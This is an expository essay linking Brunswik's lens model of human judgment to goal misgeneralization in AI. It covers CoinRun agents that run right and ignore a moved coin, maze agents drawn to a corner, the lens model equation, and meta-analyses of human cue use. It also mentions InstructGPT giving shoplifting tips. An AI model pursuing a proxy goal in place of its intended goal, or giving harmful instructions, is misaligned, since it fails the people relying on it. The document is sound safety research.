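# When a learned system trusts a cue that no longer tracks its target: the lens model and goal misgeneralization

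## Cues, targets and goals learned in training

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a trained AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. The standard example is an agent (a program that chooses actions) trained on a simple video game called CoinRun. The agent earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and kept going right. Psychologists have studied something similar in people since the 1950s, using a framework called the lens model. A person judges something hidden by a visible sign of it, and may keep trusting the sign after it stops being informative.

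### The CoinRun experiment

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game like a simpler Sonic, to test how well trained agents cope with levels they have never seen. The character starts at the far left of the level and a single coin lies at the far right, with obstacles in between, some of them moving. The level ends when the character dies by touching an obstacle, when it gets the coin, or after 1,000 time steps. The agent is rewarded only for getting the coin. The software can generate as many different levels as a researcher wants, so an agent cannot do well by memorizing a few.

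Reinforcement learning, the training method here, lets a program act, gives the results a score called the reward, and adjusts the program to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The policy is the resulting rule for choosing an action based on what the program observes. A distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin in its usual place. They then introduced a distribution shift by testing the agent on levels where the coin could be anywhere it could reach. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles to the end of the level, but it picked up the coin only when it happened to run into it. They first called this an "objective robustness failure" and renamed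 it "goal misgeneralization" in the version they published in 2022.

How completely did the agent ignore the coin? The share of coins collected is a poor guide, because anything that runs rightward through a level will hit a lot of coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, put numbers on this. They trained an agent in the same way, tried it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved, and found that it got the coin in 59.13% of them. On its own that looks like a partial success. But they also ran a crude baseline that only ever moved right, jumped right or moved down and right, and it got the coin 55.50% of the time. The gap of 3.63 points is too big to put down to chance over that many levels. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent was simply better at avoiding monsters and lava, which seems right: an agent that survives longer bumps into more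 coins. In one level it jumped up and down against the right-hand wall forever, with the coin in plain view behind it. (The 2022 publication used a different baseline, so its scores do not line up with these.)

Armstrong and colleagues were presenting their own company's fix for the problem, so they had some interest in the ordinary agent looking bad. However, a separate replication supports their result. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents with a different algorithm, repeated the training with ten random seeds, and tested the results over 1,000 episodes. When they then made the coin invisible, the agents' rewards hardly changed. Hiding the coin should have lowered those rewards if the agents had been steering towards it even slightly.

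"Move right" describes what the agent learned better than "get to the end of the level" does. When Koch and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there.

### Brunswik's picture of judgment

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who worked in Vienna and later at Berkeley, held that people seldom have direct access to the things they most need to know about. They infer them from observable signs, none of which is fully dependable. Brunswik drew this process as a lens. A hidden object on one side produces many observable signs, and a person on the other side combines them into one judgment. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the image to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, who had little interest in using it to measure anything. Brunswik added the measurement. He had visual perception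 in mind, and in 1955 Kenneth Hammond extended the model to other kinds of judgment.

A shopper buying bananas wants to know how ripe the fruit is inside the skin. That ripeness is the **target**, which lens-model papers usually call the criterion. The shopper cannot see it, but can observe **cues**: the color of the skin, how soft the banana feels, and whether it has a sticker.

**Cue validity** is the strength of the relation between a cue and the target in a given environment. In an ordinary shop, the validity of color is high and that of the sticker is about zero. **Cue utilization** is the strength of the relation between a cue and the person's judgments. If the shopper's guesses about ripeness rise and fall with yellowness, utilization of color is high, even if its validity is low. **Achievement** is the correlation between the judgments and the target. To measure it, the shopper would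 have to rate the ripeness of a few dozen bananas, then peel them all and compare the ratings with how ripe they are. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect positive linear relation between ratings and ripeness, and 0 would mean no linear relation. **Cue redundancy** is the correlation among the cues themselves. For example, yellow bananas tend to be soft.

Brunswik called cue validity "ecological validity". Many psychologists now use that phrase to mean how true to life an experiment is, so "cue validity" is less likely to be misunderstood.

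Cue validity depends on the shop's stock and utilization depends on the shopper, so either can change without the other. If the shop switches to a variety that stays green when it is ripe, the validity of color drops sharply. The shopper keeps relying on color, at least at first, so achievement drops even though the shopper is judging as carefully as before.

Real judges start with imperfect cues. In Hammond's 1955 study, which Kaufmann and colleagues describe, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47, well above zero but far from reliable. The lens model equation splits such a correlation into parts that depend on the task and parts that depend on the judge.

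Brunswik did not think that relying on a fallible cue was a mistake. Wolf (2005), in *Brunswik's original lens model*, collects statements in which Brunswik gives the rule that a well-adjusted judge relies most on the cues with the highest validity and less on the others. By that rule, the shopper was right to trust color in the old shop. An agent that treats the right-hand end of the level as the place to go is not obviously breaking the rule either, since that was always correct in training. Brunswik also attributed imperfect achievement partly to the judge, but more fundamentally to the undependable links between cues and objects in the world.

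A learner can find out how far to trust a cue from outcome feedback or from task information. Outcome feedback is the correct answer, or the reward, given after each trial. The shopper gets it by biting into the banana. Task information is an explanation of how the cues relate to the target, such as a greengrocer might give about the new variety. The CoinRun agent had only outcome feedback and was never told that the coin was the goal.

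### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for learning systems in general, whether or not they use reinforcement learning. In training, the system's behavior is consistent with both the intended goal and some other goal. In a new situation, its behavior fits the other goal and not the intended one, although the system still has the capabilities that the intended goal requires. They judge a system's capabilities by what it could do after brief tuning.

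The other goal is a **proxy goal**, which calls for nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training, but not elsewhere. Neither this definition nor the one in Koch and colleagues requires the program to represent its goal explicitly. Koch and colleagues attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps to predict its behavior, but it is disputed whether that is enough to justify the word "goal".

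In a toy example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights by watching a user, Alice. It scores each flight as a weighted sum of price, number of stops, and whether the flight is at night, then picks the flight with the highest score. Alice's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In her first recorded choice, she takes a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over a one-stop night flight priced at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight priced at 8. Under her true weights, these flights score −10, −12 and −13, so she chose the one with the highest score.

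The weights 1, −5 and 2 instead describe somebody who *likes* expensive night flights. They give scores of 9, 1 and 3, so the same flight wins, and they also predict Alice's second recorded choice. In both cases Alice took the only non-stop flight available, so the records give good evidence of how she feels about stops, but almost none about price or darkness. If the assistant learns these weights, it will predict every choice in its training data correctly and then book Alice the flight she would like least.

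The records lacked a **distinguishing situation**, one in which the proxy goal and the intended goal call for different behavior. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. Training on such a level can never penalize an agent for pursuing the proxy as well as possible. In a distinguishing level, some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen margin. The worrying kind of distribution shift is one where almost no training levels are distinguishing but almost all the levels the agent meets in use are. The original CoinRun training had no distinguishing levels. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity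 for training data that fit more than one goal in this way.

Goal misgeneralization differs from a loss of skill. If the agent had blundered into the lava as soon as the coin moved, the failure would have been what *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization, which means acting incompetently in new situations. A better model of what its actions lead to will probably help an incompetent agent, but it may make matters worse if the agent has the wrong goal, since the agent can then plan more competently towards that goal. Koch and colleagues add that incompetence mostly causes accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong goal can do arbitrarily badly by the intended standard.

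This distinction is useful only if trained agents behave coherently enough in unfamiliar settings. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with 108 agents that they had trained to seek objects of a particular shape and color in mazes. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent, they then gave every object a single score, similar to a chess rating. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, even though the training had not required a consistent ranking. These results come from small agents in toy mazes.

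Goal misgeneralization also differs from a wrongly specified reward, where the designers reward the wrong thing and the system delivers it. Koch and colleagues distinguish the two by how a misbehaving system scores on its training reward in the new situation, which is well if the reward was badly specified and poorly if the goal misgeneralized. In CoinRun, the designers rewarded the agent only for getting the coin, which was what they wanted, and its reward fell when the coin moved.

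This test can be hard to apply outside games, because nobody may know what the reward would have been. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless. It gave detailed tips when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Perhaps its training included few harmful questions, and it learned the proxy goal of giving informative answers, which suited nearly all the harmless ones. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have rewarded the shoplifting tips, in which case the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues leave the case open, and it would be hard to settle without the ratings.

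### The two vocabularies side by side

The psychologists' terms and the AI researchers' terms line up roughly as follows.

| Lens model | Goal misgeneralization | In CoinRun |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Intended goal | Get the coin |
| Cue | Feature that the proxy goal is about | The right-hand end of the level |
| Cue validity | How well pursuing the proxy serves the intended goal | Perfect in training, much weaker once the coin moves |
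| Cue utilization | What the policy responds to | The agent moves right, wherever the coin is |
| Achievement | Success at the intended goal | How often the agent gets the coin |

The table is an analogy. No published study appears to have applied the lens model equation to goal misgeneralization, and the fit has limits, discussed later. One is that a banana's ripeness is hidden under its skin, while the coin is visible on the screen.

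The analogy still holds well enough for us to ask, in both cases, why a learner comes to rely on a cue and keeps relying on it when it no longer works. One possible explanation is that the environment confounded the cue with the target, so nothing in the learner's experience could separate them. Another is that the learner favored the cue, perhaps because it was simpler or easier to notice, and would have done so even if training had included cases where the cue and target differed. A third is that nothing corrected the learner after the cue stopped tracking the target, so it kept a habit that had made sense earlier.

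## The lens model equation and what it shows when a cue fails

All three explanations concern a learner that keeps using a cue after it has stopped working. This learner can be hard to distinguish from one that has simply got worse at the task, because achievement falls in both cases. Psychologists separate the two with the lens model equation, which splits achievement into parts that fall for different reasons. L. R. Tucker gave the equation its usual form in 1964, building on work by Hammond and others.

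### Deriving the equation

For each of 60 bananas, an analyst records the cues, the shopper's guess about ripeness, and the actual ripeness after peeling. The analyst rescales the guesses and the actual ripeness values so that each set has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rescaling leaves every correlation unchanged, and it makes achievement, written rₐ, the average of ripeness times guess over all the bananas.

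The analyst first regresses the target on the cues. This means finding the weights that bring a weighted sum of the cues as close as possible to the target, by average squared error. It divides the target into a prediction and a leftover, called the residual:

Yₑ = Ŷₑ + εₑ

Yₑ is the actual ripeness, Ŷₑ is the weighted sum that best predicts it, and εₑ is whatever the cues miss. Next, the analyst regresses the judgments on the same cues, which generally gives different weights:

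Yₛ = Ŷₛ + εₛ

Here Ŷₛ is the best linear imitation of the shopper, and εₛ is what the imitation misses, such as wavering between identical bananas. Multiplying the two lines together and averaging over the bananas gives achievement as a sum of four averages:

rₐ = avg(Ŷₑ·Ŷₛ) + avg(Ŷₑ·εₛ) + avg(εₑ·Ŷₛ) + avg(εₑ·εₛ)

The two middle terms are zero because a regression's residual is always uncorrelated with every cue in that regression, and therefore with any weighted sum of those cues. This step requires both regressions to use the same cues. *Components of Correlation and Extensions of the Lens Model Equation* (Stewart, 1976) extends the equation to cases where the regressions use different cues.

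The rest is rewriting. When two quantities have a mean of 0, their average product equals their correlation times their two standard deviations. The standard deviation of Ŷₑ turns out to equal the correlation between the target and its prediction, which is Rₑ. The variances of prediction and residual add up to 1, so the standard deviation of εₑ is √(1−Rₑ²). The same holds for the judgments, with Rₛ. If G is the correlation between the two predictions and C is the correlation between the two residuals, the result is:

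**rₐ = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1−Rₑ²)·√(1−Rₛ²)**

Rₑ is the predictability of the environment. If ripeness depends partly on things that none of the cues reflect, Rₑ is below 1, and even the best use of the cues can't predict ripeness perfectly. Rₛ is the consistency of the judge, so a shopper who rates identical bananas differently from one day to the next has a low Rₛ. G, or matching, measures how well the shopper's rule agrees with the best rule for the shop. C measures whether the shopper is right about anything that the two weighted sums leave out. If C is zero, achievement is G times Rₑ times Rₛ.

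### A failed cue and a failed skill

Suppose a banana's ripeness, the target, equals its softness, the first cue, so Rₑ is 1. The shopper never touches the fruit and judges it only by color, the second cue, with an Rₛ of 0.9. In the old shop, color and softness correlate at 0.95. The prediction of the target is softness and the prediction of the judgments is 0.9 times color, so G, the correlation between the two predictions, is 0.95. The second term of the equation is zero because the target has no residual when Rₑ is 1. Achievement is 0.95 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.855.

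Now the shop brings in new varieties whose color is unrelated to their softness. The correlation between the cues falls from 0.95 to 0, so G and achievement also fall to 0. Rₛ stays at 0.9 because the shopper's guesses still follow color just as closely.

A shopper could instead stay in the old shop but lose the skill, perhaps because the lights are now too dim to see colors properly. The guesses would then follow color only loosely, and Rₛ would drop to 0.3. G would still be 0.95, because the part of the guesses that follows color would still line up with softness. Achievement would be 0.95 × 1 × 0.3 = 0.285.

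Achievement can also drop when nothing is wrong with the judge or the cue. In a bad batch of fruit, softness might be a poor guide to ripeness, which lowers Rₑ. The table assumes C is zero in that case.

| Situation | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | Achievement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old shop, shopper goes by color | 0.95 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.855 |
| Color no longer goes with softness | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Old shop, shopper can barely see color | 0.95 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.285 |
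| Bad batch, softness is a poor guide | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

In goal misgeneralization, G should fall sharply while Rₛ stays high, as in the failed-cue example. A loss of skill should look more like the example of the shopper in the dark. In this sense, the equation distinguishes a system that is competent but wrong from one that is incompetent.

It does so only roughly, because Rₛ measures how regular the behavior is, and regular behavior need not be skilled. A shopper who rated bananas by the number printed on the sticker would have an Rₛ near 1 but no skill. The CoinRun agent was competent at getting past obstacles, which no term in the equation measures. Anyone applying the equation to such an agent would need a separate test of what it can do.

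G can also fall because the judge has changed. If the shopper began judging by the stickers in the new shop, G would drop sharply, but Rₛ could stay just as high. The analyst therefore needs to check the judge's weights as well. In the example, they are 0 for softness and 0.9 for color before and after the change.

By those weights, the shopper was using entirely the wrong cue in the old shop too, and still had a G of 0.95. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) explains matching as agreement between the judge's weights and the environment's weights. That is a fair description when the cues are uncorrelated, but G compares only the predictions, and when cues correlate strongly, very different weights can produce nearly the same predictions.

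Three hypothetical shoppers each have an Rₛ of 0.9 in the old shop. One judges by softness, one by softness and color equally, and one by color. Their achievement there is 0.90, 0.89 and 0.86, which would be hard to tell apart over a few dozen bananas. In the new shop, with their habits unchanged, it is 0.90, 0.59 and 0. Rₛ also falls slightly for the shopper who uses both cues, from 0.90 to 0.83, even though that shopper has lost no skill. Color and softness no longer rise and fall together, so their weighted sum varies less, and the same amount of wavering makes up more of the variation in the guesses. A modest drop in Rₛ after a change is therefore weak evidence of incompetence.

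Psychologists also multiply G by Rₛ to get a score for the judge that leaves out how predictable the environment is. Karelaia and Hogarth call this product "linear cognitive ability". In the two-cue example it falls from 0.855 to 0 even though the shopper judges the same way as before, so the name is misleading when the environment changes.

Multiplying G by Rₑ instead estimates how accurate a simple formula would be if it applied the judge's own weights with perfect consistency. Karelaia and Hogarth put the mean accuracy of such formulas at 0.64, against 0.55 for the people whose weights they use. A formula copied from the shopper would score 0.95 in the old shop but still score 0 in the new one, because greater consistency doesn't help when the cue is wrong.

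### What the studies of people found

Karelaia and Hogarth collected lens model studies from 1954 to 2006. Their working paper reports results for 259 task environments from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 individual judgments. The published version of *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008) covers a slightly different set, so its averages may differ a little. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* (Scholten, Schumacher and Kelber, 2026) gives the published set as 249 environments from 86 studies.

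Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*, used a narrower set of 31 studies with 49 judgment tasks. They excluded every study in which people received feedback or could learn, reasoning that managers and physicians often get little feedback on their accuracy. They also corrected for measurement error, which tends to weaken observed correlations.

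| Average | 2007, all environments | 2007, no chance to learn | 2013, before correcting for measurement error | 2013, after correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement (rₐ) | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Matching (G) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Predictability (Rₑ) | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Consistency (Rₛ) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Residuals (C) | 0.05 | 0.09 | left out | left out |

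The two analyses are closer than they look. Most of the environments in the 2007 paper let people learn over several blocks of trials, and the averages for the other 67 are quite close to the uncorrected averages from 2013. The corrected figures need some caution because many studies did not report the reliability of their measurements. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann had to fill the gaps with figures from other research or an assumed reliability of 0.90. For one group of students, the corrected consistency came out above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

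Matching (G) is the component most closely tied to accuracy. Across the environments in the 2007 paper, achievement correlated 0.77 with G, 0.52 with Rₛ and 0.40 with Rₑ. G is also the term that a failing cue lowers. However, these figures describe judges in one environment at a time, so they don't show how far a judge's G typically drops when the environment changes.

Experience did not clearly improve matching. Experts had a lower average G than novices, 0.68 against 0.83, but they also faced less predictable tasks. After allowing for differences between the tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found no effect of expertise on matching, though experts were more consistent. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann likewise found that experts were no more accurate overall than students, although only one of their studies compared the two groups on the same tasks. Experts seem to apply their rules more consistently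 than novices without having better rules, so a consistent judge may still rely on the wrong cue.

Karelaia and Hogarth found that G was lower on average in tasks with redundant cues. Its mean was 0.89 with no redundancy, 0.78 with some and 0.76 with a lot. Mean achievement was 0.61, 0.53 and 0.54 respectively. The two-cue example, by contrast, might lead one to expect redundancy to raise G, since overlapping cues let a judge with the wrong weights perform adequately.

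Part of the reason is that redundant tasks tend to have more cues, and people match the environment less well when there are more than three. With the number of cues held constant, redundancy had no significant effect on achievement or consistency. It still had a negative effect on G, though this was clear under one estimation method (p = 0.009) and doubtful under another (p = 0.072). These results don't contradict the example, because the meta-analysis compares different people doing different tasks, while the example keeps one judge's weights fixed and changes only the correlation between the cues.

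Redundancy did seem to matter for learning. In tasks with highly redundant cues, the product of G and Rₛ averaged 0.83 where people had a chance to learn and 0.46 where they had none. In tasks without redundancy, the averages were almost identical (0.73 and 0.72). The highly redundant groups are small (12 and 13 environments), but the highest average came from people who had learned with overlapping cues. We cannot tell from a high score in such a setting which of those cues they had learned to use.

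Mean achievement was similar in laboratory and field studies, at 0.56 and 0.52. G was lower in the field, at 0.74 against 0.83, but every field task had more than three cues, and the difference was no longer significant when Karelaia and Hogarth compared them with laboratory tasks that also had more than three. The studies differed much more in cue redundancy, which was absent from about 62% of the laboratory studies but present in every field study. Among highly redundant tasks, achievement averaged 0.61 in the field and 0.36 in the laboratory, though only seven laboratory tasks were in this group.

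This affects how strongly a high G counts as evidence. A judge can get a high G by relying on the wrong cue when cues overlap, as they do in the field, but not in a laboratory task with uncorrelated cues. Karelaia and Hogarth mention that Castellan, in *Comments on the "Lens Model" Equation and Analysis of Multiple-Cue Judgment Tasks*, and a later paper had criticized the usual interpretation of G on mathematical grounds. They saw little sign of the problem in their own data, but suggest this may be because so many of the studies used uncorrelated cues. Their finding therefore offers little reassurance about a system trained on data with overlapping cues.

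### What a high C can reveal

Both regressions use only the cues the analyst thought to record. Suppose ripeness equals 0.6 times color plus 0.8 times smell, and color and smell are unrelated. A shopper uses exactly these weights, so she is never wrong, but the analyst has recorded only color.

In the analyst's figures, color predicts ripeness only moderately, with an Rₑ of 0.6, and the shopper looks somewhat inconsistent, with an Rₛ of 0.6. G is 1, so the first half of the equation comes to 0.36. But the residuals of both the ripeness and the guesses come entirely from smell, so C is 1, and the second half adds 1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Achievement is therefore 1, and an analyst who ignored C would mistake a perfect judge for an inconsistent one.

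Something like this may happen in real studies. Karelaia and Hogarth report a mean C of 0.13 when judges had to work out the cue values themselves, against 0.03 when the experimenter supplied them. The mean was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. They infer that judges were using information missing from the investigators' models.

C can also rise without a left-out cue, if the target depends on the recorded cues in some nonlinear way and the judge has picked this up. For instance, bananas might be ripest at a middling softness, and a shopper who knows that will judge ripeness better than any weighted sum of the cues. The overall mean of 0.05 depends partly on an assumption, because many experimental papers gave no value for C and Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for them. They considered this reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data.

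A C near zero does not prove that the list of cues is complete, either. If an analyst recorded only softness in the two-cue example, C would not show that the shopper was going by color.

### Other limits

The equation assumes that a weighted sum describes both the task and the judge well. Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues, whose objection Scholten and colleagues summarize, doubt that people carefully weigh every cue. They propose that a person may check the most valid cue first and stop as soon as it settles the choice. A regression can fit such a person's choices quite well while misdescribing how the person makes them. Kaufmann and colleagues add that when cues do not combine additively, it may be impossible to determine any one cue's importance. The problem is probably worse for the CoinRun agent, whose policy is a neural network that turns screen images into actions through many nonlinear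 steps. A low Rₛ for such an agent might mean only that the analyst's model was too simple.

The analyst also needs a measurement of the target for every case. Some studies use another person's opinion instead. In one that Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann include, 13 physicians rated the severity of heart failure, and the criterion was a single physician's judgment. "Achievement" then means agreement with that physician, who may rely on the same doubtful cue as the others. Similarly, if the ratings of a chatbot's answers follow the proxy, G will stay high throughout.

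Correlations also miss some important errors. A shopper who rates every banana two points too ripe can still have an achievement of 1. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the method implicitly treats errors in either direction as equally bad, which may not suit real decisions. For example, mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is far worse than the reverse.

The most important limit when a cue fails is that each regression fits a single set of weights to all the cases. Suppose the shop changed its stock halfway through the study and the analyst pooled all the bananas. If the averages and spread of the cues stayed the same, the correlation between color and softness would be 0.475, and achievement would be about 0.43. The shopper would look mediocre throughout, even though the guesses were good in the first half and useless in the second.

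Scholten and colleagues similarly object that a single set of weights for the judge doesn't show how people change their use of cues as they learn. They instead use both choices and response times to estimate how a person's sensitivity to the validity of the cues develops with experience. An analyst can still use the lens model equation by fitting it separately to the cases before and after the change, but has to know when the change happened.

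## First view: training never separated the cue from the target

Suppose that every soft banana in a shop is yellow and every firm one is green. A shopper who judges by color and a shopper who judges by softness will make the same guess about every banana and get the same feedback when they bite into it, so their experience in the shop can't teach either of them which cue to trust. If the shop later stocks a variety that stays green when soft, the shopper who judges by color will start making mistakes, but only through bad luck, so on this view the fault lies in the environment rather than the learner.

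If color, softness and ripeness each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, ripeness equals softness, and color and softness have correlation ρ, then a shopper who uses color as the guess makes an average squared error of 2(1 − ρ). The error is 2 if color and softness are uncorrelated, 0.1 if ρ is 0.95, and 0 if ρ is 1. At 0.95, a shopper who tried enough bananas could still discover that softness is the better cue, because color leads to occasional errors. At 1, no number of bananas would reveal this, because weights on color and softness of 1 and 0, ½ and ½, or 3 and −2 would all give identical guesses until the stock changed.

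An outside observer has the same difficulty. Hursch, Hammond and Hursch warned in 1964 that a task's statistics affect the results of a judgment study, and they gave formulas for the limits those statistics place on achievement. This effect is why the shopper who went by color could score so well in the old shop. Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999) summarizes the 1964 paper and many of the experiments that followed it.

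### Experiments with overlapping cues

Mumpower and Hammond (1974) came close to testing this view directly. They trained 16 students on a task with two cues, teaching half of them to rely on one cue and half on the other. They then paired students with opposite training and had each pair agree on ten judgments. In these ten trials, the cues correlated at 0.90 for half the pairs and were uncorrelated for the other half. Afterwards, each student tried to predict their partner's judgments.

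Students who had worked with uncorrelated cues were much better at this (p < .001). When the cues overlapped, a partner who used the "wrong" cue gave nearly the same answers as one who used the "right" one, so students had little to learn from. Holzworth reports that the gap disappeared once the other students also saw trials with uncorrelated cues, which suggests that they had been able to learn all along and had lacked only the evidence. The study was small, with four pairs in each condition, and the students were learning another person's rule. Still, it is good evidence for the view because changing only the environment removed the problem.

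Most experiments on redundancy instead tested whether overlapping cues make a task easier or harder to learn. Naylor and Schenck (1968) gave nine groups of ten students 200 trials each, with two cues that correlated at 0, 0.4 or 0.8 and three levels of overall predictability. Achievement rose with redundancy, especially in the more predictable tasks.

The design makes it hard to tell whether the overlap between cues helped the students. In a follow-up, Schenck gave students two equally valid, uncorrelated cues with a multiple correlation of 0.90, and then raised the correlation between the cues. Schmitt and Dudycha (1975), in *Positive and negative cue redundancy in multiple cue probability learning*, point out that keeping the task equally predictable meant making each cue more valid. By the standard formula for two cues, each cue's validity has to rise from 0.64 to 0.85 when the correlation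 between them rises from 0 to 0.8. The students may have done better only because each cue had become a better guide on its own.

Knowles, Hammond and colleagues (1971) tested 108 students over 50 trials and included negative correlations, where one cue tends to be high when the other is low. Students learned fastest when the cues had a high positive correlation and slowest when they had a high negative one. But Lindell and Stewart (1974) tested 80 students at five levels of correlation from +0.8 to −0.8 and found that performance was better when redundancy was lower.

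The study by Knowles and colleagues had a similar flaw. They kept the task's predictability fixed and always made the best weight for one cue twice that for the other. Schmitt and Dudycha object that this made the validities very different across conditions. In the regression, the cue with the smaller weight has a validity of about 0.8 when the cues correlate at +0.8, but about −0.4 when they correlate at −0.8, even though it still deserves a positive weight. In the second case, a student who looked only at how that cue correlated with the answers would give it a negative weight, so the slow learning is not surprising.

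Two different correlations between the cues can give the same overall predictability, and Schmitt and Dudycha used this in their own experiments. They fixed the validities at 0.6 and 0.2, made the two cues together explain about 90% of the variation in the target, and compared a correlation of 0.89 with one of −0.63. Ten people in each condition made 150 estimates and saw the correct answer every time. Achievement was about the same in both conditions. People applied their rules more consistently when the correlation was positive, but their matching (G) was much worse. A second experiment with a less predictable target gave the same pattern.

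The weights show why. With the positive correlation, the best weights were 2.03 and −1.61, so the target depended mostly on the difference between two cues that nearly always moved together. Each cue had a standard deviation of 10 points, but their difference had one of only about 5. People's weights were closer to the plain validities and barely favored the better cue. This counts against blaming the environment entirely, because 150 correct answers contained enough information for people to do much better than they did.

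Miller and Sarafino (1970) found something similar with five cues whose validities ranged from 0.6 down to 0.2. One group had uncorrelated cues. For the other, the three weakest cues correlated with each other at 0.75. This second group had lower achievement and gave too much weight to the overlapping cues. They seem to have counted much the same information three times. If those three cues were unrelated to the other two, their best weights would have been about 0.52, 0.12 and −0.28, compared with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 without the overlap.

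Armelius and Armelius (1973) tried to find out whether learners fail to notice the overlap between cues or notice it and fail to use it. They used a suppressor cue, which is unrelated to the target by itself but helps to correct another cue. For example, the lighting in a shop is unrelated to a banana's ripeness, but knowing about it helps a shopper judge the banana's color. After 42 students had learned such a task, the researchers asked some to reproduce the correlation between the cues and others to reproduce the validities. In the groups with overlapping cues, the reproduced correlations were close to the true ones, as were most of the reproduced validities. The researchers concluded that the students had learned the relations but could not adjust the weights they gave the cues accordingly.

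That conclusion is less certain than it sounds. According to Holzworth, the reproduced correlations did not differ between the groups, although one group had seen uncorrelated cues. Armelius and Armelius attributed this to a general expectation that cues go together, but the same expectation could have produced some of the accurate answers in the other groups. Better evidence comes from a 1972 study in which Knowles and colleagues asked 36 students which combinations of cues were likely to occur. The students had learned the correlations, but how accurately they had learned them depended on the sign and size of the correlations.

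Researchers also disagree about which weights people settle on. Armelius and Armelius (1974) found that another 64 students weighted cues by their validities and ignored the overlap between them. Brehmer found no support for that idea in a 1971 experiment, and reported in 1974 that people did learn the proper weights for overlapping cues when the task was predictable enough.

*A Behavioral Assessment of the Weights Applied to Redundant Cues* measured weights differently, by letting 39 students choose which of five cues to use for each prediction. The more the two most valid cues overlapped, the further the students' choices were from the best ones, and the less weight they gave to the most valid cue. So overlap can make a learner rely less on the right cue, which matters little until the cues are no longer correlated.

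### Moving the coin in some training levels

The cues never agreed perfectly in these experiments, but they did in the original CoinRun training. A natural test is to break that agreement in some CoinRun levels and see what the agent learns.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the published version of the original CoinRun work, trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in 0% to 20% of the levels. Randomizing just 2% of them greatly reduced how often the agent skipped the coin and went on to the end, and randomizing more helped further. The ordinary levels already varied a great deal in their obstacles and enemies, but the coin was always at the end, and the agent needed its position to vary too.

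Varying the target's position in training helped less in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and the agent learned to go to the corner. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in successive runs. The agents got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze but still used location as a guide until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising. One likely reason is that going to the corner and then looking around for cheese still works well when the cheese is always nearby. Such levels separate the cheese from the exact corner, but hardly from the area around it.

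### Why a few separating cases may not be enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how rare distinguishing levels, which separate the cue from the target, have to be before ordinary training can miss them. In their setup, these levels make up a share α of the levels in training and a larger share β of the levels met in use.

A level counts as distinguishing even if only some of the policies that are perfect for the proxy goal lose more than the chosen margin, C, on the intended goal. For example, a mouse's intended goal might be to reach the cheese, and its proxy goal to reach the top left corner. If the cheese is elsewhere, one mouse could go to the corner and stay there, while another could touch the corner and then fetch the cheese. Both satisfy the proxy goal perfectly, but the first fails the intended goal.

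Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the average reward over the training levels, but only approximately. Suppose it stops at a policy whose average is within ε of the best possible, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if α ≤ ε, at least one such policy pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and falls short of the best possible score on the intended goal by more than βC.

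The proof builds such a policy. In every non-distinguishing level, the policy pursues the proxy perfectly, which by definition loses nothing on the intended goal. In distinguishing levels, it pursues the proxy in a way that loses more than C. It can lose at most 1 in any level, and only a share α of the training levels are distinguishing, so its average loss in training is at most α, and therefore at most ε. In use, a share β of the levels are distinguishing, so its average loss is more than β times C.

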